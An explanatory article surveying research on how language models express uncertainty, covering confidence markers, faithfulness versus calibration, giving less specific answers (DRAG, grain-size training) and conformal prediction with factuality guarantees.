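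Another weakness is that a language model scores decisiveness. *MetaFaith*, by Liu and colleagues, extends this work and compares several scoring methods with people's ratings of 300 hedged answers. The original set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings, while a revised prompt with a newer model reached 0.67. Small differences between the 2024 scores therefore mean little. The main result is more reliable, because models without special instructions didn't hedge at all, and seeing that doesn't require precise scoring. *MetaFaith* reaches a similar conclusion with 16 models and ten datasets.

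A model's stated confidence can be faithful but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If a model gives the same false date in all 20 samples, "I am certain" faithfully describes its state but is a bad guide to the truth. If a model is right 60% of the time and says "60% sure" after every answer, it is calibrated, but it is unfaithful whenever its samples all agree. In tests by Liu and colleagues, leading methods for matching confidence to correctness mostly failed to improve faithfulness and sometimes reduced it.

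### Hallucination as confident error

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Gal Yona, Mor Geva and Yossi Matias give a reason for developers to aim for faithfulness, even though readers want to know whether a claim is true. They propose reserving "hallucination" for a *confident* error, meaning false information without an appropriate qualification. Under this definition, a false claim that the model marks as doubtful is a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

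The proposal is meant to avoid the loss of many right answers when a model declines to answer but can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the simulation described earlier, the model lost about half of its right answers at an AUROC of 0.71. At 0.85, the top of the range the researchers found for realistic factual questions, it would still lose about 28%. The loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more, which no method the researchers know of reaches on such questions.

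If a model has a calibrated confidence of 60% in each of 100 answers, about 60 of them will be right. A model that must avoid errors has to withhold all 100, though it could provide them if it were allowed to mark them as doubtful. Yona, Geva and Matias compare a model that marks its doubts to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from guesses rather than for knowing everything.

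Yona, Geva and Matias also argue that faithfulness is easier to achieve than freedom from error. To avoid every error, a model would have to detect which of its beliefs are true, and it may not contain the information needed to do that. To be faithful, it only has to report how stable its own answer is, which is a fact about the model itself. It would still make some errors consistently, which they call "honest mistakes" and which only more knowledge can correct.

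The argument is strongest where readers can use a doubtful answer, perhaps by checking it or starting a search from it. But the claim that the trade-off between usefulness and truth "dissolves" goes too far. Someone who can act only on information that is 95% reliable has to ignore all 100 answers in the example, just as if the model had declined. This reader still loses the 60 right answers because the model is poor at separating them from the wrong ones. The marker usefully leaves the decision to a person who knows the stakes, but it doesn't show which 60 are right. The new definition also reduces the number of hallucinations without removing any false statements, so its benefit depends on readers taking notice of the markers.

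Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can obtain faithful markers. Yona, Geva and Matias cite growing evidence that training models to follow instructions and please users reduces their ability to gauge their uncertainty. But on a multiple-choice test, Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with this later training had better calibration and discrimination than the base versions on all three confidence measures they used. The effect probably depends on the training and the test. Across models, Tao and colleagues also found confidence less reliable in subjects such as law and history than in mathematics and biology, which is a particular problem for factual questions.

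Teaching the markers with fixed examples creates another problem, which Yona, Geva and Matias call the bootstrapping paradox. The right marker depends on the model's current uncertainty, which can change while the examples stay fixed. If an example expresses doubt about a fact, but the model's uncertainty about that fact is already low or later falls, the example teaches the model to overstate its uncertainty.

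### Newer methods: prompts, rewards and rewriting

MetaFaith avoids the paradox by leaving the model unchanged. A language model is given a master prompt and writes instructions based on *metacognition*, the human ability to monitor one's own thinking. These instructions tell the answering model to reflect on its confidence and express any doubt in its answer. They work with any model that follows instructions, including those available only through a commercial service. Liu and colleagues report that the method improved faithfulness by up to 61% across 14 models. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred its results to those from simply asking the model to express uncertainty.

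Five of the six people behind MetaFaith later reported that this kind of prompting lowers task accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes their alternative, a training method. The model writes several answers to each question, with a confidence score after every sentence. The reward depends mainly on how closely these scores match the agreement among the answers, and also on correctness, calibration and format. Because the model generates the answers during training, the target for the scores changes as the model does, which removes the main cause of the bootstrapping paradox.

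The unusual part is a bonus for self-assessment. After each answer, the model predicts what share of its sentences have an accurate confidence score. With F for the true share and F′ for the prediction, the quality of the self-assessment is

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)².

If an answer's faithfulness is above the average for its group, the training multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose four of five sentences have accurate scores, so F = 0.8. A prediction of 0.8 gives Z = 1 and doubles the advantage, while a prediction of 0.2 gives Z = 0.64 and multiplies it by 1.64. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no bonus, so a model isn't rewarded for correctly predicting that it did badly.

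After training, a separate language model replaces the scores with suitable phrases and edits the text to read naturally. Because this step is separate, a developer can change the style for a new audience without repeating the training. The separation also avoids a known weakness of reinforcement learning, which tends to settle on a few phrases when, as here, the faithfulness measure wouldn't penalise repetition.

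Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on ten tasks. They report gains of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy. Human judges preferred the wording to the strongest alternative's in 96% of comparisons on average. The 63% and MetaFaith's 61% are both best cases, so typical gains are smaller. Yona, Geva and Matias also warn that with any such training, a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without using any information about its own state. High faithfulness scores alone can't rule this out.

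Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the answering model alone and edit its output. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the confidence in the answer, for example from the agreement among 20 samples.
2. Correct this estimate with a formula fitted to answers already known to be right or wrong.
3. Look up phrases that readers associate with the corrected level of confidence.
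4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those phrases.

The correction in step 2 is *Platt scaling*. It turns an average confidence μ into σ(w · logit(μ) + b), where logit(μ) = log(μ/(1 − μ)), σ is the inverse of the logit, and w and b are fitted numbers. If w = 1 and b = −1.8, for example, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.60.

Step 3 requires care because the usual ranking of phrases may not hold for a given model. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the phrases that GPT-4o used on science questions, and "almost certain" has a mean probability of 0.68, below the 0.71 for "I think". Yeh and colleagues therefore put each phrase into many statements and had three language models rate how confident each statement sounded. They store the spread of the ratings as well as the average, since readers agree more about some phrases than others.

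Using agreement among samples, the procedure reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% for five open models on three question sets. The reduction was still 30% to 62% when Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on one question set and applied it to another. They also report better "faithfulness", but they define it as how little readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning the truth, so those results aren't evidence about the model's own uncertainty.

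The main weakness is the choice of readers. The same three small language models rated the phrases and judged the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues checked these models against human ratings, but they measured the reported gains only with simulated readers. Band and colleagues had tested their paragraphs on both simulated readers and people.

### Which part is doubtful?

Even a perfectly calibrated "probably 10 March 1879" doesn't show which part of the date is doubtful, because one marker covers the day, month and year. With the 20 samples from the earlier example, a model could instead report all the candidates: "40% 14 March 1879, 35% 10 March, otherwise another day in 1879." The reader could then see that the year is firm and that the two leading dates together account for 75% of the probability.

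The training by Band and colleagues encourages this kind of answer, since the reward depends on the probability given to the right answer even when it isn't the leading one. When a user asks for one date, this fully meets the objection. In a biography with 30 facts, a list of alternatives for each would be unreadable, and the methods for longer texts make compromises. Liu and colleagues train models to give one score to each sentence, which they consider a good balance between efficiency and clarity. But "Einstein was born in Ulm on 10 March 1879" then gets a low score because of the day, although the town and the year are secure. The objection therefore applies much more to sentence-level markers than to markers in general.

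A single number also doesn't show why the model is unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that the question may be ambiguous or the model may lack the fact, and they regard telling these cases apart as an open problem. If the model says "It depends on what you meant", the user can clarify the question. If it says "I do not recall", the user can look elsewhere.

### Markers in the hands of software

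Many answers go to a program before any person sees them. A database's date-of-birth field can store "10 March 1879" but not "probably", and if the program drops the word, the database records a doubtful date as fact. Confidence expressed in phrases is the hardest kind for a program to handle because it needs another model to interpret them, while numbers are much easier.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models to signal uncertainty in two ways. One version gives a confidence score after its answer, and the other inserts a fixed marker into its reasoning whenever that reasoning appears unreliable. Both greatly reduced overconfident errors on factual tasks, and software can use either signal to start a document search before the model gives its final answer. This fits the role that Yona, Geva and Matias foresee for uncertainty in *agents*,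 systems that use tools to carry out tasks. A model that can detect its own uncertainty can search only when necessary and weigh the results against its existing beliefs.

But stated confidence doesn't automatically control what an agent does. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models to predict price movements that were close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They gave a prediction in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question and in 54% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators, although their stated probabilities barely changed. Only 7.5% of the responses with the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. A program that traded on every prediction would have acted on many coin flips, most of which it could have avoided by checking the stated probabilities.

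Programs also combine claims, and separate confidence scores are often not enough for that. If a model assigns 80% confidence to a person's birthplace and 80% to the birth year, the chance that both are right can be anything from 60% to 80%, depending on whether the errors tend to occur together. For ten claims at 95% each, the chance that all are right is between 50% and 95%. A program that needs the whole record to be correct also needs information about how the errors are related, which the individual scores don't contain.

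## The case for giving a less specific answer

The case for less specific answers is that an unsure model should claim only what it can support. A record that gives only the year of Einstein's birth, 1879, is true without a caveat, and a program that cannot store the word "probably" can often still store a year.

The philosopher Paul Grice described a human version of this principle in 1975. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, including quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for) and quantity (be as informative as the conversation requires, but no more). These two maxims conflict when a speaker lacks the detail the listener wants. In Grice's example, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". This is too vague for planning a visit, but naming a town would have been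 a guess. The listener can also infer that the speaker doesn't know the town.

### How people choose a level of detail

Psychologists call an answer's level of detail its *grain size*. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) proposed that people give the most precise answer they are sure enough of. A witness to an accident might consider giving the time to the nearest minute, then five minutes, then quarter of an hour, and stop at the first one she is, say, 90% sure of.

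The experiments tested this on students answering general-knowledge questions, not on real witnesses. In the first experiment, 40 students gave both a narrow and a wide answer to each of 40 questions about quantities. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, for example, they gave a two-year period and a ten-year period. They then imagined being expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give.

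The students chose the narrow answer 41% of the time. Overall, 32% of the narrow answers and 75% of the wide ones were right, and the answers they chose were right 59% of the time. They did much better than chance at judging when to give the narrow answer, since half of the narrow answers they gave were right, compared with 21% of those they held back.

Two further experiments also recorded the students' confidence. In the last one, a correct wide answer earned 1 shekel and any wrong answer cost 1 shekel. A correct narrow answer earned 2 shekels on half of the questions and 5 on the others. The higher reward lowered the confidence that students required before giving the narrow answer from an estimated 74% to 58%. A simple threshold on this confidence predicted about 90% of their choices, compared with 76% for a model in which students weighed the two answers against each other.

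The threshold rule is easy to follow, but it can make a student give a wide answer when a narrow one is worth the risk. Suppose a student is 40% sure of a narrow answer worth 5 shekels and 80% sure of the wide one. The narrow answer has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 = 1.4 shekels, and the wide one 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. But a student with a threshold of 58% would give the wide answer. Even so, the students' choices would have earned them an average of 14.6 shekels over all 40 questions, compared with 9.3 for always giving the wide answer and 3.5 for always giving the narrow one.

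People also tend to give more detail than their knowledge supports. In the second experiment, the students' average confidence in their narrow answers was 45%, but only 28% of those answers were right. When they had equal confidence in a narrow and a wide answer, the wide one was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found a larger gap in 1997, when they asked people for ranges that would contain the true value 95% of the time. Fewer than half of the ranges contained it, and people would have had to make them about 17 times wider to reach 95%.

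Overconfidence may not be the only reason people give overly specific answers. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) argue that people also avoid answers that sound absurdly vague. Someone might be sure only that Disney released *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* between 1880 and 1970, but few people would give that answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore add a second requirement, that an answer must be informative enough to be worth giving. When no answer is both safe and informative, people often give one they aren't sure of, though they may prefer "don't know" if it is available.

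A speaker should make an answer less specific as long as the result is still useful, and decline to answer when it would no longer be.

### Retreating up a tree of categories

*Hedging Your Bets*, a 2012 paper by Jia Deng and colleagues, describes an early machine version of this idea for image recognition. Their method uses a tree of categories, in which a kangaroo is a marsupial, a marsupial is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. The probability of a broad category is the sum of the probabilities of the narrow ones inside it, so moving up the tree never lowers the probability. The method aims to give as much information as possible while keeping the overall error rate below a chosen limit.

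For each image, the method picks the category with the highest value of

(r + λ) × p,

where p is the probability that the category is right, r is the information it gives, and λ is a number that controls caution. Suppose a photograph has a 70% chance of showing a kangaroo, a 95% chance of showing a marsupial, and is certain to show an animal. Let these answers be worth 1, 0.6 and 0.1 units of information. With λ = 0, the values are 0.70, 0.57 and 0.10, so the method picks "kangaroo". With λ = 1, they are 1.40, 1.52 and 1.10, and it picks "marsupial". With λ = 10, they are 7.70, 10.07 and 10.10, and it picks "animal". The method searches for a value of λ that keeps errors within the limit.

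Unlike the students' threshold, this rule accounts for how much the detail is worth. But it needs a ready-made tree of categories and a probability for each one, and a language model that writes free text supplies neither directly.

### Combining answers that disagree

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, developed a method that needs only the model's own sampled answers. *Decoding with Response Aggregation*, or DRAG, has two steps:

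1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Have a language model find the most specific answer that is consistent with all of them, or reply "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

DRAG samples several answers from a model and combines them into one based on what they have in common. ChatGPT's answers for the birthday of the economist Mark Bils included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, which combine into "1958", the correct year. If the samples for a birthplace are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, a majority vote gives Hamburg, whereas DRAG gives Germany. Taking more samples, or making them more varied, tends to produce vaguer answers.

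Yona and colleagues created a test format called GRANOLA QA (for "granularity of labels") so that an answer such as "1958" could earn credit. Each question has a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For the author of the play *The Adding Machine*, the list is "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". To build their test set, they took 12,452 questions from an existing collection, looked up short descriptions of the people and places involved, and had a language model write the broader answers. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the added answers were true, though some were out of order or too obvious to be informative.

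The test measures accuracy, which counts a match with any answer on the list, and informativeness, which gives less credit for broader matches. Yona and colleagues applied both measures to two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. With ordinary answers, accepting broader matches raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, because the models rarely gave broad answers. With DRAG, the same change raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

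These gains compare two ways of marking the same answers, so they don't show how much DRAG reduces errors. The smaller PaLM 2 model's ordinary answers were wrong 50% of the time. DRAG and prompts that let the model decline both reduced this to between 35% and 37%. But the model declined about 20% of questions with such a prompt and about 7% with DRAG. With DRAG, it gave many more answers that were correct but broad.

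PaLM 2 is several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. The lasting result is that a method can avoid a similar number of errors while leaving fewer questions unanswered, though it loses some detail. Subtracting from these rounded figures gives a fall in the share of fully specific right answers from about 45% to about 37%, so DRAG must have made some already correct answers less specific or withheld them.

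### Training a model to choose the level itself

DRAG has to generate and combine several answers whenever someone asks a question. Ellinger and Groh instead used sampling only to prepare training examples, so that the model could later give a suitably broad answer in one attempt. Most of their examples concern the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 prominent people. They prepared each one as follows:

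1. Sample 20 answers from the model they intend to train.
2. Work out the broader values that each answer implies. For example, 14 March 1879 also implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century.
3. Find the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers share.
4. Rewrite the model's own answers to state this value, keeping their wording where possible, and use them for training.

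In the earlier Einstein example, 15 samples gave a date in March. If the other five dates all fall outside March, the month is one sample short of the 16-sample threshold. All 20 samples agree on the year, so the model learns to answer "1879". If at least 16 samples contain a usable date or place but no value reaches the threshold, the model learns to say "I don't know".

The right level of detail depends on the model. For LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model in the study, the target answer was a full date for only 89 of 3,418 training questions about prominent people and "I don't know" for 748. For Gemma 4 31B, the largest, the target was a full date for 1,318 of 4,339 questions and "I don't know" for only 105.

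Facts such as who founded a company have no fixed sequence of broader values, so Ellinger and Groh used a recognition test for them. They compared each correct answer in a list from the GRANOLA data with 20 wrong ones of the same type and level of detail. The model passed a level only if it gave the correct answer a higher average token probability than all 20 wrong ones, under three wordings of the question. They started with the broadest answer and kept the most specific one the model passed before its first failure.

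This was a hard test, with only 69 to 85 training questions per model, most of which had the broadest answer as the target. Adding these questions to LFM's training still raised its accuracy on places from 37% to 48%. However, recognition is weaker evidence of knowledge than the sampled answers, because a model may rank the right name above 20 wrong ones without being able to produce it unaided.

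### What the training achieved

Ellinger and Groh compared the trained models with the originals and with three ways of getting broader answers without training: a prompt asking for the most detailed answer the model was confident in, DRAG with 20 samples, and cutting all answers down to one fixed level, such as the year or the country. They picked the fixed level after seeing which one scored best on the test, so it is a strong baseline.

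On their main score, a correct answer earns up to 100 points depending on its specificity, declining earns 0, and an error loses 100. The table shows the average scores.

| Model and subject | Original | Prompt | DRAG | Best fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM 1.2B, dates | −74 | −74 | −36 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral 3B, dates | −24 | −20 | −33 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen 9B, dates | 20 | 22 | 36 | 29 | 38 |
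| Gemma 31B, dates | −3 | 7 | 20 | 30 | 16 |
| LFM 1.2B, places | −34 | −33 | −35 | −8 | 10 |
| Ministral 3B, places | −12 | −25 | 17 | −4 | 5 |
| Qwen 9B, places | −19 | −17 | 18 | −8 | 12 |
| Gemma 31B, places | 19 | 33 | 20 | 19 | 17 |

Training clearly improved the three smaller models on both subjects. On dates, it also gave them their highest scores, but its leads over DRAG for Qwen and over the fixed level for LFM were too small to be reliable. On places, DRAG scored higher than training for Ministral, Qwen and Gemma, but only its lead for Ministral was statistically clear. DRAG worked poorly with LFM because the model sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the answers.

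Gemma gained less. Training improved its score on dates, but shortening its answers to just the year worked better. On places, the prompt worked best, and it needs no training or extra samples.

These scores don't show whether a model improved by giving broader answers or by declining more often. Ellinger and Groh also report scores without the penalty for errors, and the difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers. That share and the published accuracy together give the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

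| Model and subject | Original: right / wrong / declined | Trained: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | 14 / 86 / 1 | 56 / 14 / 30 |
| Ministral, dates | 38 / 61 / 0 | 70 / 10 / 20 |
| Qwen, dates | 61 / 39 / 0 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| Gemma, dates | 50 / 48 / 2 | 63 / 36 / 2 |
| LFM, places | 31 / 65 / 4 | 48 / 8 / 44 |
| Ministral, places | 44 / 56 / 0 | 32 / 6 / 62 |
| Qwen, places | 40 / 59 / 0 | 65 / 18 / 17 |
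| Gemma, places | 59 / 40 / 1 | 61 / 39 / 0 |

Ministral improved on places because it went from answering every question to declining 62% of them. It gave fewer right answers than before, even though broader answers counted as right. Qwen's results on places are much better evidence for giving less specific answers. Its share of right answers rose by 25 percentage points, and it declined only 17% of the questions.

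A control experiment with LFM supports the use of shared values. Ellinger and Groh trained one copy of the model on the shared values and another on the model's own single answers, rewritten in the same style. The second copy did slightly worse than the original model, so extra training and rewriting alone can't explain the gains.

### New questions, and Gemma's lost abstentions

The models also answered types of questions they hadn't trained on, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. When asked who wrote the poem *Henriade*, the original LFM wrongly answered "Jean Racine". The trained version said that a French author wrote it, which is true, since the author is Voltaire. Accuracy on these questions rose for all four models, and Qwen's went from 20% to 53%.

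Gemma's accuracy also rose after training, from 25% to 36%, but its abstentions fell from 51% of questions to 3% and its wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%. For every 100 questions, the trained model gave about 11 more right answers and 37 more wrong ones. The original model's response ranked higher in 1,103 comparisons under a rule that places a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. In 916 of these, the trained model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

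Ellinger and Groh suggest that the fixed threshold of 16 samples may have led Gemma to answer despite some disagreement among its samples, but they didn't retrain it with a different threshold. The choice of people may also have contributed. Gemma's samples mostly agreed about these prominent figures, so very few of its training examples taught it to decline. It was then asked about more obscure topics, where it often should have declined.

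On these questions and two other test sets, all four models were more likely to give a broader answer when the original model had been less confident, so training didn't simply make all answers vaguer. The strength of this effect varied greatly. On SimpleQA, the odds of a broader answer from LFM were about 1.3 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence, according to an automated judge. For Qwen on the new question types, they were about 11 times as high. Some results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were inconclusive after adjusting for the length and detail of the original answers.

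### Agreement among samples is not truth

Asked 20 times when the chemist Harold Urey was born, Gemma gave 1898 every time. The original model's single answer was 29 January 1898, and the trained model shortened this to "1898". Urey was born on 29 April 1893, so the shorter answer is also wrong. Gemma also answered in all 20 samples that the Kenyan president Jomo Kenyatta died in Nairobi, but he died in Mombasa.

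Training a model to give only the details its samples agree on works when errors vary from one sample to the next. For the death of the film director David Lean, Gemma originally gave the date 20 April 1991. Its samples agreed only on April 1991, and the trained model gave that answer, which is correct because Lean died on 16 April. If the samples all repeat a learned mistake, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

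The method could have given the broader, true answers that Urey was born in the 1890s and that Kenyatta died in Kenya. But it broadens an answer only when samples disagree, and here they didn't disagree enough for it to go that far. Agreement among 16 of 20 samples therefore doesn't mean an answer is 80% likely to be true. Controlling the rate of false answers requires choosing the threshold using known facts, as conformal methods do.

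People are also sometimes wrong when they are certain. In the second experiment by Goldsmith and colleagues, when students were certain of an answer, they were right only 69% of the time for narrow answers and 81% of the time for wide ones.

### Can vagueness hide ignorance?

A broad answer is easier to guess than a specific one. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a model could say someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia without having learned anything about that person. In their experiments, ordinary accuracy fell steeply for less popular subjects, but accuracy levelled off when the models used DRAG and broader answers counted as correct. Yona and colleagues conclude that the models know broader facts about obscure subjects, but some of those answers may have been good guesses.

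They suggest that a test could also ask for reasoning or evidence, and note that the issue depends partly on what counts as knowledge. They also distinguish informative answers from trivial ones that follow from the question alone, such as "Earth" for a birthplace. Ellinger and Groh also compare the models' answers with stock phrases such as "an author". The trained models beat these phrases more often than the original models did, but still not in most cases.

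A lucky guess can make a test overstate what a model knows, but a correct "Russia" is useful to someone who only wants the birthplace, however the model got it. But a guess based on a person's name will be wrong when the name suggests the wrong country, and agreement among samples offers little protection because they may all rely on the same clue.

A vague answer can also hide the limits of a model's knowledge. Grice's holidaymaker can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town, because a helpful speaker would have named it. But someone who reads "Einstein was born in 1879" can't tell whether the model left out the day because it was unsure or because the year was enough. The model could avoid this by adding that it is unsure of the exact date.

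### Facts without a natural hierarchy

Dates are the easiest answers to make less specific because every day belongs to one month, one year and one century. Places are harder. Ellinger and Groh use a database to look up a city's country. They assume that a model that names the city also knows the country, but they acknowledge that the lookup can add information the model didn't have.

People and organisations fit many categories. Yona and colleagues note that a model could describe Michael Madhusudan Dutta by his nationality, his occupation or, in principle, his shoe size. They use short database descriptions to select the features worth mentioning, and one result is "an Indian poet". But a feature that is important in general may not help a particular user. After training, Qwen replaced a wrong name for the wife of the actor Paul Gross with "a Canadian actress and producer". That would be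 enough for a profile of Gross, but a user addressing an invitation to his wife would need her name.

As a next step, Ellinger and Groh suggest having a stronger model combine the samples into a broader answer, as DRAG does, and using recognition tests to check whether the original model supports that answer. This would remove the need for a fixed hierarchy when creating training examples, but they concede it would also make the level of detail harder to measure. Their human judges already found this difficult, and two working independently agreed on only 68% of 200 pairs of answers.

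A speaker can also widen an answer by listing alternatives. Luna, Higham and Martin-Luengo (2011) studied this in people in *Regulation of Memory Accuracy with Multiple Answers* and called it the *plurality option*. "Hamburg or Bonn" needs no hierarchy and can be much more informative than "Germany". Ellinger and Groh recognise that such answers can be useful, but the grading method they use can't evaluate them.

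Some questions have no less specific answer that is still useful. If a patient asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, the only answer broader than "yes" is "yes or no", which gives the patient no information. A model that is unsure must then decline to answer or say how confident it is.

### Combining broader answers with confidence markers

Ellinger and Groh propose combining less specific answers with confidence markers, though they haven't tested this. "In 1879, probably in March" would suit the Einstein samples, since all 20 give that year and 15 give that month.

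If the marker relied on the same samples as the answer, though, it would express complete confidence that Urey was born in 1898.

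## How conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee

A developer has to test a model on questions with known answers to find out how often its answers are true at a given level of confidence. Conformal prediction uses the results to set a threshold and guarantees a limit on the error rate for new questions, even if the model or its confidence scores are poor.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators introduced conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains its most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*, step by step.

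### From past errors to a range of years

Suppose a model guesses people's birth years, and a developer wants to turn each guess into a range that contains the true year at least 90% of the time. The permitted share of misses, α, is then 0.1. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set, here 99 people whose birth years the developer knows and the model didn't see in training.
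2. Give each person a score that is higher when the model is further from the truth. Here, the score is the number of years between the guess and the true year.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 12 years.
4. For a new person, include every year within 12 years of the model's guess. If the guess is 1880, the range is 1868 to 1892.

With n calibration examples, the threshold is the score of rank

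⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The proof that the range works starts with a 100th score, which the developer could calculate if they also knew the new person's birth year. If the 99 people and the new one come from the same source in no particular order, and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has a probability of 1/100.

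The range contains the true year exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold. This happens when the new score is among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores, which has probability 90/100. In general, the new score is at or below the kth smallest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α.

The only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 100 people was equally likely. The errors don't need to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

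Using n + 1 instead of n matters when the calibration set is small. With 50 examples and a 90% target, the formula gives the 46th smallest score, for coverage of 90.2%. Using the 45th, because 45 is 90% of 50, would give coverage of only 45/51, or 88%. With eight examples, the formula gives rank 9, which doesn't exist, so the range must include every possible year. A developer needs at least 9 examples for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%.

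If there are no ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The range for 99 people therefore has coverage between 90% and 91%, at most one percentage point more than the developer requested.

The proof holds for any model, but a less accurate model produces a wider range. If the guesses were nearly random, the 90th smallest error might be 400 years, and the range would still be reliable but too wide to be useful. The choice of score also affects the width. A fixed 12 years on either side is too wide for famous people and too narrow for obscure ones. The developer could instead divide each error by the spread of the model's sampled answers. If the 90th smallest of these ratios is 2.5, someone whose samples have a spread of 2 years gets a range of 5 years on either side, and someone with a spread of 20 years gets 50.

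The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new people. By chance, a set of 99 people may include too many easy cases, which makes the threshold too low. A formula from Angelopoulos and Bates implies that, with 99 people, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets.

### A sentence as a set of statements

A prediction set for a date can be a range of years, but nobody can list every acceptable biography of a person, so some methods build the set from the model's own samples. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that such a set can't contain a right answer that the model never samples. If the right answer appears among the samples for only 70% of the calibration questions, no threshold gives 90% coverage.

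Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to use the set without listing it. One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Each output y then stands for the set of all statements that entail it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}.

Their example is Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, which was Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Suppose a model wrongly names Louisville, another place in Kentucky.

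| Output | Statements in its set | Does the set contain the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Louisville, Kentucky | Any that place his birth in Louisville | No |
| Born in Kentucky | Those above, and any that name another place in Kentucky | Yes |
| Born in the United States | Those above, and any that name another place in the country | Yes |
| No claim at all | Every statement | Yes |

An output is correct exactly when its set contains the truth, so the probability that it is correct is the coverage of its set. A weaker output has a larger set, just as a range of 12 years on either side contains more years than one of 5. Choosing how far to back off from an answer is therefore the same as choosing the size of a prediction set.

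The rest of the procedure closely follows the birth-year example. For each calibration question, the developer prepares outputs at increasing levels of caution. The question's score is the lowest level at which the output is correct and stays correct at every higher level. If the table's rows are levels 0 to 3, the Lincoln question has a score of 1. The developer then uses the score of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the level for new questions.

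The proof also applies here. The score of a new question is at or below the chosen level with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it is, the output at that level is correct. Mohri and Hashimoto call the result *conformal factuality*.

The condition that the output must stay correct matters because a language model can introduce a new mistake when it rewrites an answer. If the output were right at level 1, wrong at level 2 and right at level 3, its score would be 3. The guarantee still holds, but the chosen level may be more cautious than necessary.

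### Removing claims from a longer answer

The theorem applies to any way of weakening an output that ends with no claim at all. Mohri and Hashimoto used a simple one, which removes doubtful claims:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The scoring method that worked best compares the claim with five further answers from GPT-4 to see how many support it.
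3. The procedure removes the claims that don't score above the threshold, and GPT-4 joins the others into a new text.

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) restates the conformal score of a calibration answer as the highest confidence given to any false claim in it. Suppose a biography has five claims with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the claims at 0.7 and 0.3 are false. The biography's conformal score is 0.7. Removing every claim scored 0.7 or lower leaves only true claims, but it also removes the true claim at 0.6, because that claim scored lower than a false one.

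With 99 such biographies and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 80th smallest of their conformal scores. At least 80% of new biographies should then contain no false claim. This standard is stricter than measuring factuality claim by claim, since a text with 29 true claims and one false one fails.

An annotator only has to check each claim once, rather than every possible shortened version of the text. This works only if GPT-4 neither adds nor loses information when it joins the claims.

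Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method around the end of 2023 on 50 inputs from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. For biographies, the share of outputs without a false claim rose from about 25% (30% in the paper's introduction) to about 80%, and the method kept around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points from about 75%, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the gain was similar, but the method removed only about 10% of the steps.

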